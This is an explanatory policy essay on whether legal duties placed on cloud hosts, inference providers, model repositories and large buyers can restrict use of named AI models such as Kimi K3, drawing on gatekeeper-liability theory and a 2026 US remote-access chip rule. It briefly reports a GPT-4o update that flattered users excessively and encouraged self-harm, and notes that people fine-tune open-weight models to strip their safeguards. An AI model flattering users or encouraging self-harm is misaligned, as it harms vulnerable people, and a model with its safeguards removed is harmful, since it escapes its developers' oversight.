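# Can duties on cloud hosts, inference providers and large buyers control the use of particular AI models?

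## How an AI model reaches its users and where a duty can be placed

Most people who use an AI model reach it through a company that did not build it. One firm rents out the computers, another runs the model and sells access to its answers, and another builds those answers into a product. A government that wants to restrict a model can put legal duties on these intermediaries, which can grant or refuse access to it. Under one version of this approach, which lawyers call gatekeeper liability, the law holds a third party responsible because it could have prevented someone else's misconduct by withholding a service.

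On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the download site Hugging Face. The files came to about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* (2026). A government outside China that wanted less of its economy to run on K3 would have little hold over Moonshot but much more over the companies that would supply K3 to businesses, because only a few of those companies are large. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than half of the cloud market. According to an article in Lawfare, the Trump administration has reportedly weighed an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. But anyone who has already downloaded K3 can keep, copy and run it, and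 a duty on Amazon does not affect a copy on someone's own server. Can duties on the few large firms achieve enough despite those copies?

### Closed and open weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of what people call "open source" AI is only open-weight, since the release leaves out the training data and pipeline.

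A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, slow down or cut off a customer, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. Casper and colleagues add that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it, even though nobody can reliably prevent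 people from using and sharing existing copies.

Developers have tried to withdraw models after releasing them. In 2024 Microsoft researchers deleted their language model WizardLM 2 a few hours after its release because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Something similar happened in 2026 with a Microsoft image model. The original is no longer on Hugging Face, but a user there, M-vdBerg, offers an unmodified copy in *Mage-Flow*.

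People also modify copies of a model. They make derivative models by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples), compressing, merging or distilling (training a new model on an existing model's outputs). Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. The eventual user needs no skill for this because, as Tse and colleagues describe, a professional team can remove the safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download. A rule against one named model therefore has to specify whether it also covers derivatives, and the firms under the rule have to be able to recognise them.

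Developers can delay the loss of control over a model by releasing it in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights last. Z.AI could have stopped at any point before that last step, but no developer can close a model again once its weights are public.

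### The routes from developer to user

The shortest route is the developer's own service, where one company can end all use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that this amounted to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The episode shows that a government can completely withdraw a closed model. It is also an extreme case of over-blocking, in which a firm refuses lawful customers or uses to protect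 itself from liability. To obey an order that covers only some users, a developer needs to know who its customers are before the order arrives.

An open-weight model usually goes next to a model repository, a site that stores and distributes weights, of which Hugging Face is the best known. A repository can delete a model, make people apply for access, or leave the files up and make them harder to use. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe how Hugging Face went through these options in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a far-right message board. The chief executive at first suggested keeping it online with more warnings and without the interactive demonstration and one-click deployment. Staff later blocked access altogether. A repository under a duty would have to screen uploads or answer complaints, and also look for re-uploads.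 An unaltered copy is easy to match because it has the same digital fingerprint as the original, but fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the fingerprint. The repository's operator can see that someone downloaded a model but not what they do with it afterwards.

The weights may go from the repository to a cloud host, which rents out computing power on which customers run what they choose. Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud hosts can secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break rules. They say hosts can work out whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computation the job has used, largely from information hosts already have, but neither fact identifies the model. A host ordered to keep K3 off its machines would therefore have to either ask customers what they run, forbid K3 in its contracts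 and close the accounts of those it catches, or look inside customers' workloads, which conflicts with the confidentiality many of them pay for.

An inference provider is in a much better position to see how a model is used. It runs the model on its own or rented machines and sells access to the outputs, so it chooses which models to offer, and every request crosses its systems. It can stop the use of a model on its service simply by removing it from its list. Bresnick counted at least 16 providers headquartered outside China that offered DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026, including Amazon's Bedrock service. Providers can also apply finer controls. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found commercial technology in production for fifteen of them, including account identification, output filters, limits on the rate of requests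 and an off switch. Those ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium capability. Some providers may be harder to enlist. The registry of *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of inference services, has 13 entries for developers' own services and 11 for the largest cloud companies, but also three for decentralised providers such as Akash, which typically pool machines from many owners.

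Amazon rents out computers and also sells the outputs of models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the actors between computing power and the final user and shows that several firms work at more than one level. A law that puts one duty on "cloud companies" would ignore the difference between these roles, because a company sees much more of how a model is used when it runs the model than when it rents out the machine.

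The next party in the chain is the company that builds the model into a product or into its own operations. Large companies of this kind, and public bodies that do the same, are enterprise buyers. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) observes that the builder of a product decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. The builder also knows what the model is for, which a cloud host can only guess. Under a duty not to use K3, an enterprise buyer would have to find and replace every instance of K3 in its systems, including those inside software bought from suppliers. Some of these companies download the weights and run them on their own hardware, without a cloud host or an inference provider. They are still identifiable organisations with legal departments, so a duty on buyers reaches them when duties on hosts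 and inference providers do not.

The last link in the chain is the user's own machine, where no firm can refuse to run the model. Who can run a model this way depends on its size. Mage-Flow needs roughly 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming graphics card can supply, while K3, at 1.56 terabytes, needs data-centre hardware. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the added risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Even private users rarely avoid intermediaries entirely. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the software that runs models locally, describes how these users depend on Hugging Face to find, convert and load models. They depend on it mostly at the start, since the machine can stay offline after the download.

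### The forms a duty can take

Governments can write the duty itself in several ways, and a single law may combine them.

- Strict liability makes the firm pay for harm done through its service, however careful it was.
- A duty of care makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Buytaert's comparison is with bars, which many US states hold liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.
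- Notice and removal obliges the firm to act once somebody has told it about a particular model or customer, and not before.
- A know-your-customer duty obliges it to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before supplying it.
- Licensing forbids a transaction until the government permits it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended this to some sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.
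- Disclosure obliges a firm to publish or report facts. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, even developers of open-weight models must publish a summary of their training data.
- A procurement condition uses the government's own purchases: it will not buy the model, or will not buy from firms that use it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, lists procurement bans among the measures Washington has preferred to a blanket ban.

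These forms differ in who decides what to refuse. Under a licensing rule, officials decide case by case. Under strict liability, the firm has to guess which customers will cause harm, and it can always avoid the risk by dropping a model that earns it little. Moonshot's terms for K3 include a private version of a licensing rule, under which high-revenue companies that resell the model as a service need a separate agreement. Like a government, Moonshot places this requirement on companies it can find. ComplexDiscovery notes that the same terms let anyone download K3 and run it themselves.

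### Two aims that call for different tests

A government may want people to use a model less, even if nobody misuses it. It may fear that its companies will come to depend on a foreign supplier, that sensitive data will leak, or that a rival country's industry will win the market. Bresnick raises the market concern, arguing that when American data centres serve Chinese models, Chinese developers gain revenue and Beijing gains influence.

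Preventing serious misuse is a different aim. It concerns the few people who would use the model for, say, a cyberattack or a weapon, and hardly concerns other users. Srikumar and colleagues make a related distinction between reckless use, which comes from poor information or judgement, and deliberate misuse, which they think may require governments to invest in public safety and preparedness as well as in safer products. Public debate tends to blur these distinctions. The Lawfare article observes that people have debated open weights largely as a matter of existential risk and near-term misuse, yet liability for hosting Chinese models would fall mostly on ordinary business customers.

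A duty's coverage is the share of a given kind of use that passes through firms under that duty. People who use the model without going through any such firm are uncovered users. Coverage has to be worked out separately for each kind of use. To take invented figures, a duty on inference providers might cover nine-tenths of the business use of K3 but only one-tenth of its use by organised fraudsters. The same duty would then come close to protecting market share but mostly fail to stop the fraud.

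Coverage can also shrink through displacement once the duty takes effect, as blocked users move to a supplier, tool or place that the duty does not reach. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to recreate real people's likenesses. Its users organised an archiving effort, and more than 5,000 of the models turned up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Buytaert would allow a government to block a model's release only if, among other things, the block would do more than shift access to another country or channel, and the same test seems fair for duties on intermediaries.

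Displacement can even work against the duty's aim. An American company that uses a Chinese model through an American inference provider does not send its data to the developer. If the provider drops the model to avoid liability, some customers will pick a different model, but others may switch to the developer's own service in China and send their data there. A government worried about dependence might accept that trade-off, but one worried about data security probably should not.

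Large companies are unlikely to use a forbidden model on an anonymous server to save money. A determined criminal needs only one working way to reach the model. It is harder to be confident about people with little skill who would send a harmful request to a hosted model if that were easy. If it were not, they might or might not take the trouble to download one.

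## When making a third party liable prevents misconduct: gatekeeper theory

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries, but might be able to stop it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. Most later writers start from his account.

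A gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense acts by refusing to cooperate. Cunningham's *Beyond Liability* (2007) distinguishes this from whistleblowing, in which the third party tells the authorities or the public. A cloud host acts as a gatekeeper when it closes a customer's account and as a whistleblower when it reports the customer to the police. A law can require the host to do either or both.

### Kraakman's four conditions

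Enlisting a third party costs money and annoys innocent people, so Kraakman thought it worthwhile only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can practicably impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have little or no private incentive to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
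4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Direct penalties come first because they are usually simpler. If the threat of a fine or prison stops the wrongdoer, the state need not make anyone else keep watch. But penalties work badly against people whom the police cannot identify, who live abroad, or who have nothing to lose. Private incentives can also reduce the need for a legal duty. An auditor who approves false accounts may lose other clients, so auditors would do some checking even if the law did not require it. The cost of detection includes both the checkers' wages and the lawful customers whom a nervous gatekeeper turns away.

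The third condition covers the main objection to putting duties on AI intermediaries, which is that a wrongdoer whom one gatekeeper refuses can look for another who is careless or corrupt, or do without the service. Because the condition must hold whatever wrongdoers want, a duty does not meet it if it stops only the people who will not bother to get round it, even if that is most people.

A company listed on an American stock exchange cannot avoid auditors by checking its own books, because the law requires it to file accounts certified by an independent accountant, but no law requires someone who runs an AI model to use a cloud host. People use hosts because they lack the hardware or do not want to maintain it, and a host has power over them only as long as that remains true.

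Taken literally, the condition would rule out many laws that most people want to keep. For example, teenagers get alcohol from older friends, but few people think this is a reason to let shops sell it to them. It seems more sensible to apply the condition to each group of wrongdoers separately and ask how many of them have an alternative they would use.

The condition also requires that gatekeepers *will* act. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) says that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and that gaps can open between gatekeepers when several work on one transaction. An AI model may pass through a repository, a cloud host and an inference provider, each of which could assume that another has done the checking. Firms can also rearrange their business so that a duty no longer applies. *A Gatekeeper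 Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (Martin, 2021) describes how Amazon has routinely avoided strict liability for defective goods from outside sellers by structuring its marketplace so that it does not legally count as a "seller" or "distributor". If the law put a duty on inference providers alone, one of them might rent out machines with the model already installed and call itself a cloud host.

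### Keeping wrongdoers out or supervising them

Kraakman divides gatekeepers into bouncers and chaperones. A bouncer excludes wrongdoers, as a shop does when it refuses to sell alcohol to a child. A chaperone supervises people in a continuing relationship and steps in when they misbehave, as a law firm can while it prepares a client's share offering. Bouncers need a test that identifies wrongdoers before serving them. Chaperones learn much more about the people they supervise, but also come to rely on those people for income.

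Cloud hosts and model repositories see little of how people use a model, so they mostly act as bouncers. An inference provider can act as both a bouncer and a chaperone. It acts as a bouncer when it drops Kimi K3 from its list of models. If the law allows K3 but forbids using it to write malicious code, the provider has to act as a chaperone and watch requests as they come in.

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a newer arrangement, which it calls the enforcer-firm, in which regulators order the largest companies to police their business partners. The US Food and Drug Administration expects Pfizer to ensure that suppliers and outside laboratories follow its safety guidelines, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has ordered American Express to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres. These firms must write inspection rights into their contracts and punish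 partners who break the rules.

Van Loo thinks enforcer-firms are stronger than traditional gatekeepers because an enforcer-firm is usually a customer of the companies it polices, or at least a partner they badly need, so its threat to stop doing business can ruin them. A traditional gatekeeper is paid by the company it polices. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, once ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off on Facebook's reports, and Facebook could respond by hiring someone else. By this reasoning, a large bank that tells its software suppliers to remove K3 is in a stronger position than a cloud host that tells the bank to do so, since the host would be threatening its own source of income. Van Loo does not endorse the arrangement. He considers it too new for firm conclusions, and he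 worries that it gives companies quasi-regulatory power with little transparency or public involvement.

A powerful firm may still choose not to enforce the rules. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Bendix and MacKay followed Apple and Facebook from 2010 to 2020, when the FTC wanted both companies to police the developers of apps on their platforms. Both ignored the FTC at first, but Apple later complied in full, while Facebook kept failing to comply. Bendix and MacKay attribute the difference to how visible the misconduct was. Parents found their children's unauthorised purchases on their bills and complained to Apple, the press reported the complaints, and the FTC took notice. Developers collected Facebook users' data in secret, so users did not know to complain. Fines in the tens of millions of dollars were too small to matter to either company.

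Two companies are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that duties on AI hosts would be hard to enforce. Someone who receives a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it, let alone whose computers ran the model. A regulator would therefore receive few complaints about a negligent host and would have to inspect hosts itself.

### Liability for internet companies

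In the early 2000s scholars applied this theory to internet companies. They argued that governments have trouble finding wrongdoers online, while intermediaries can find them more easily and are well placed to monitor their own systems. *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (MacCarthy, 2010) reports this argument and credits Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley with describing intermediaries as the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Mann and Belzley argued that the internet had strengthened the case for intermediary liability because it made the firms behind large classes of transactions easier to identify and let those firms monitor users more cheaply, while anonymity made users harder to pursue directly.

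Mann and Belzley proposed considering three schemes, and only where the intermediary could feasibly control the conduct: ordinary liability for damages, removal after notice, and a "hot list" of parties with whom intermediaries may not deal. A ban on hosting certain named models would be a hot list of products. They expected pressure on intermediaries to achieve less where people can exchange files directly with each other. They expected pressure on payment companies to work well, because a few firms dominate the market and an illegal seller whom they drop has trouble finding another way to get paid. The market for hosting open-weight models at scale is concentrated, like the payments market, but people can also copy the weights among themselves, as they do with pirated music.

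Zittrain (2006) argues in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that regulators could leave the early internet mostly alone because, when they did need to act, they could make the companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's content remove it or identify the wrongdoer. Those companies had taken on that role for business reasons, and peer-to-peer networks showed that a change in technology could move users away from them. AI hosts likewise owe their role to the price of hardware and the size of models.

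*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) argued for ending the broad immunity that these providers had from liability for spreading computer viruses. Providers control the connections through which malicious code enters the network, and they could help trace its authors. Mann and Belzley doubted that liability would add much, because providers were already making substantial efforts against viruses for commercial reasons. The two sides disagreed over whether Kraakman's second condition holds, which depends on the industry. An internet service provider suffers directly when infected machines flood its network and slow it down, but an inference provider usually doesn't suffer directly when a customer defrauds strangers in another country.

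More recent work has moved towards liability. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics no longer justifies broad immunity for platforms, because platforms can profit from bad actors and can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. Spier and Van Loo say that courts and legislatures granted the immunity partly from fear of discouraging innovation and partly because they assumed that market incentives would be enough. The argument about monitoring applies well to inference providers, which handle every request. It is weaker for hosts, which would have to inspect work that they have promised to keep confidential.

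### Why a liable firm refuses lawful customers

In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, Assaf Hamdani explains why strict liability can make an intermediary too cautious. A service provider receives only a small part of the value that a customer gets from the service. If the provider has to pay for all the harm a customer causes, it compares that harm with its own small fee and turns away customers whose activity is worth far more than the harm it does.

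Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A cloud host earns $500 a year from a customer, after its other costs. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the customer will cause harm for which the host must pay $10 million. The expected loss is

1/10,000 × $10,000,000 = $1,000.

The host would lose $500 a year on average by serving this customer, so it refuses. It would refuse all 10,000 such customers, although on average only one of them would do harm.

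Suppose the host can screen customers for $100 each, and screening catches 80% of those who would cause harm. The remaining expected loss is $200, and the cost of screening brings the total to $300. This is less than $500, so the host accepts the customers who pass. Screening raises the highest risk the host will accept from a 1 in 20,000 chance that a customer causes the harm to a 1 in 5,000 chance. Cheap, accurate screening therefore greatly reduces over-blocking.

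The host's choice also depends on the form of the duty and on how much money the host has to lose:

| Situation | Host's expected cost per customer | Expected profit if it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no screening | $1,000 | –$500 |
| Strict liability, with screening | $300 | $200 |
| Duty of care that screening satisfies | $100 | $400 |
| Strict liability, host has only $1 million, no screening | $100 | $400 |
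| Strict liability, host has only $1 million, with screening | $120 | $380 |

Under a duty of care, the host pays only for screening, so victims bear the $200 of expected harm that screening misses. The host therefore accepts some customers it would refuse under strict liability, such as one who brings in $250 but would cost the host $300 under that rule.

A host with only $1 million cannot pay a $10 million judgment and would go bankrupt. Its own expected loss is $100, so screening would cost more than it saves. The host therefore accepts every customer, including those larger hosts have refused. Strict liability can thus push risky customers towards the hosts with the least money and the least reason to screen. A government could require hosts to carry insurance, but it could enforce this only against hosts it can find.

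The careful host also ignores what the service is worth to its customers. If each of the 10,000 customers gains $2,000 from it, serving them all is worth $20 million to them and $5 million to the host, against an expected harm of $10 million. Refusing them prevents the harm but gives up the $25 million. Hamdani worries about this gap between private and social value.

*Gatekeeper Liability*, a 2003 article by Hamdani, showed how the market can unravel when a host raises its price to cover its liability. A host that cannot tell good customers from bad ones has to charge everyone for the risk. In the example, it would need to earn $1,000 from each customer to break even. Suppose half the lawful customers leave at that price, while the one criminal stays because the service is worth more to him. The risk per customer is now 1 in 5,000 and the expected loss from each is $2,000, so the price has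 to rise again and more lawful customers leave.

Strict liability can also discourage a firm from monitoring for misconduct. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reviews research on companies that are liable for their employees' misconduct. Monitoring helps such a company prevent misconduct, but it also produces evidence that others can use against the company when prevention fails. If that risk is large enough, the company will monitor too little or not at all. A cloud host that keeps detailed records of what its customers run would face the same problem. Possible remedies are to make the firm liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor, or to stop courts from using the results of its own checks against it.

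Cunningham found that auditors, too, have long resisted any commitment to look for fraud. Gatekeepers may fear that once they show they can do a task, the law will hold them responsible for doing it. A host may therefore choose not to build a good tool for recognising K3 in customers' workloads, because having one would remove its best excuse for not looking.

Dollar figures don't capture all the harm to people whom firms refuse to serve. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to host what users post. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) objects that Kraakman's definition deals only with preventing misconduct and pays little attention to the rights of the people a gatekeeper can refuse. A researcher who loses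 a cloud account because her work on malicious software resembles an attack loses more than the money she paid for it. If the law gives her no right to an explanation or an appeal, the host has little reason to correct its mistake.

Now suppose the dangerous customer owns a computer that can run the model. If the host refuses him, he runs it at home, and the expected harm is still $1,000. The host makes the same decision as before, because refusal ends its liability whether or not it prevents the harm. According to the Harvard forum article, one known flaw of gatekeeper liability is that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. In the worst case, the host cuts off 9,999 lawful customers without stopping the one criminal.

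Screening has the same weakness, though it does less damage. If every criminal the host catches can use another machine, the host spends $1 million on screening 10,000 customers and prevents nothing. With these numbers, screening is worth its cost to society only if more than one in eight of the criminals it catches have no other way to do the harm. A duty to screen could therefore be worthwhile even if most of the criminals caught find another way.

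### Elephants, mice and imperfect rules

The American privacy lawyer Peter Swire described the problem of escape in a 1998 article, *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*. Elephants are large organisations with offices, staff and money in a country. They cannot hide, so national law can reach them. Mice are small and mobile, multiply quickly, and can start again elsewhere when the authorities shut them down. Swire was writing about privacy law on the internet, but the distinction also applies to K3. Amazon is an elephant, as is a bank that builds K3 into its software, while someone who downloads K3 and rents a server under a false name is a mouse.

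Lawrence Lessig had already answered this kind of pessimism in general terms in *The Zones of Cyberspace* (1996). A rule can work well enough without working perfectly, because making an activity harder reduces it even if some people carry on. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu developed the argument in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They argue that governments control much of what happens online by putting pressure on local intermediaries, and that they aim to keep an activity down to a level they can accept.

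Swire and his critics can all be right, because Swire explains who will comply, while Lessig, Goldsmith and Wu explain why partial compliance can be enough. Whether it is enough depends on the government's aim. Economic dependence on K3 adds up across many businesses, so most of it ends when the large companies stop using the model. With a biological weapon, one small actor could cause all the harm, and the acceptable number of successful attacks is close to zero.

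The argument that obstacles deter misconduct also assumes that each wrongdoer has to overcome them. Every burglar has to break through a locked door himself, but once somebody has published a copy of an open-weight model without safeguards, everyone else can download it. Hardware requirements are a longer-lasting obstacle, because each user of a very large model needs access to expensive machines, however many others have already run it.

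### The conditions applied to closed and open-weight models

Whether direct penalties are inadequate, as Kraakman's test requires, depends more on the user than on the model. A fraudster in a country that will not extradite him is out of reach whether he uses Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 or K3. An ordinary company is easy to find and afraid of fines, so a government that wanted companies to stop using K3 could ban its use directly. In that case a duty on hosts fails Kraakman's test, though it may still be convenient. Van Loo notes that conscripting businesses was crucial to introducing the personal income tax, and that an agency can oversee large firms it already regulates more easily than a new category of firms. Supervising a handful of cloud companies may cost less than inspecting thousands of their customers.

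Companies that serve their own closed models probably have stronger private incentives to prevent misuse. If criminals use Fable 5, the headlines will name Anthropic, and Anthropic can lose customers. If they use K3 through one of many inference providers, Moonshot's name is on the model and the provider may never be mentioned. A legal duty would therefore add more to the provider's incentives. It would add most for providers that compete on price and have little reputation to protect, but they are also the most likely to ignore it.

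Misuse is also easier to detect with a closed model, because the developer knows which model is running and can read the requests, even if it does not know who is sending them. An inference provider can detect misuse of an open-weight model nearly as well, provided it recognises derivatives of that model. Detection is harder for a cloud host, because customers who intend harm will lie about what they run, and searching workloads intrudes on all the other customers.

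A wrongdoer barred from Fable 5 can try a stolen account or a reseller, but the requests still go to machines that the developer controls, and the developer can block them once it notices. But it cannot stop the wrongdoer from switching to another model. A fraudster who wants convincing emails does not need Fable 5 in particular, so even complete control of one closed model may not reduce fraud much.

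With an open-weight model, the user can also keep the same model and change where it runs. A well-funded gang might manage that with K3, but a lone amateur probably could not. With a model as small as Mage-Flow, Kraakman's third condition fails for anyone who has the files and a good gaming computer. It comes much closer to holding for a company that wants to run K3 but has no data centre and would not risk hiring an unlawful host.

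## Duties on cloud hosts that rent out computing power

A company that rents servers from Amazon to run Kimi K3 gives Amazon a name, a means of payment and an order for particular chips. Amazon counts the hours because it bills for them. It can also see how heavily the chips are used, how much data moves in and out, and which internet addresses the servers connect to. From these figures, Amazon can often tell what sort of job the customer is running. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them. A finished model runs on far fewer chips, and their load rises and falls with the number of people using it.

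Amazon ordinarily does not know that a customer is running K3, and it does not see what anyone asks the model. The weights and requests sit inside software that the customer controls, and encryption hides them as they cross the network. There are clues, such as a new customer whose servers fetch 1.56 terabytes from Hugging Face on the first day. But a fine-tuned copy of K3 is about as large as the original, a compressed copy is smaller, and a customer who wants to hide the model can upload the files from elsewhere under any name. On many rented machines, the host could technically read the memory to identify the model, but its contracts generally forbid this, and a bank that keeps account records on the same cloud would not want an exception.

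### Four roles for a host

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes four roles for hosts: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. These roles suit the training of very powerful models, which is the paper's main concern. Regulators have used the amount of computation as a rough sign of how dangerous a new model might be. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. At typical efficiency, that is about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for more than nine months. A host can estimate how much computation a customer uses from its own bills, without opening the customer's files, and would be unlikely to overlook a customer of that size.

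The figure does little to help a government control the use of an existing model, because the bill for a hundred chips is the same whether they run K3 or a model that nobody objects to.

The securer's role then matters mostly for closed models. A host that stores the weights of Fable 5 for Anthropic can keep thieves from publishing them, but K3's weights are already public. Record keeping is useful for open models too. If the police trace a fraud to a rented server, the host can tell them who rented it and how they paid, whichever model was running. Such records may deter customers who signed up under their own names, but not someone who paid with a stolen card.

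Verification is weakened most, because a host can still check who a customer is and who owns it, but mostly has to take the customer's word for which model it runs. Businesses that sell to the public are an exception. An inference provider that rents machines and sells access to K3 has to advertise that it offers the model, so its host can check the provider's price list.

A host can also still enforce restrictions, since it can cut off any customer within minutes, but someone else may have to identify the customer. Under a notice-and-removal duty, a regulator or a victim would do that. The host would then stop the customer from using K3 on its machines, but the customer could move the files to another host the same day.

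### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department recently put a duty on hosts around the world that depends on who the customer is, not on which model the customer runs. American export controls had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China but not the rental of chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to 2009, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, advised that they did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014.

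Chinese companies used a gap in US chip rules to gain access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, put billions of dollars' worth of the chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a smaller case, in which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.

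The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it is already binding while the public comments on it.

The rule regulates rental indirectly, through controls on chips. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The data centre can be in any foreign country. Officials decide applications case by case.

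A host that takes on such customers after its chips have arrived also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the host had no part in the original sale. Hosts that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

Under a second requirement, exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them there. The bureau requires this because it thinks buyers in these countries are especially likely to pass chips on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

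Chip exporters therefore have to find out whom a data centre serves, and the data centre has to find out who its users are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Neither can safely avoid asking, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a firm deliberately avoids the facts. This partly addresses the problem that liable firms may prefer not to investigate their customers.

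The rule does not restrict any particular model. An American company can run K3 on any number of chips. A host needs a licence to give a Chinese company significant computing power, even if that company runs only American models. The bureau also used the rule to abolish an export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and nobody had enforced.

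In one case, a host has to know something about how its chips are used. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large number of chips to recommend products, but needs a licensed host if it wants to run a chatbot on them. A host can ask the retailer which it is doing and look at the pattern of traffic, but both kinds of system answer a stream of small requests from the public. To tell them apart reliably, the host would probably have to inspect what the chips are running.

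Commerce has to decide licence applications and investigate evasion, but its commitment to the rule is uncertain. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though the bureau normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced it through.

### How many chips count as significant

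The bureau set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published figures, an H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner:

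| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Racks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, 32 to a rack | about 15,800 | about 760 | about 24 |
| GB200, 72 to a rack | about 40,000 | about 300 | just over 4 |
| GB300, 72 to a rack | about 60,000 | about 200 | just under 3 |

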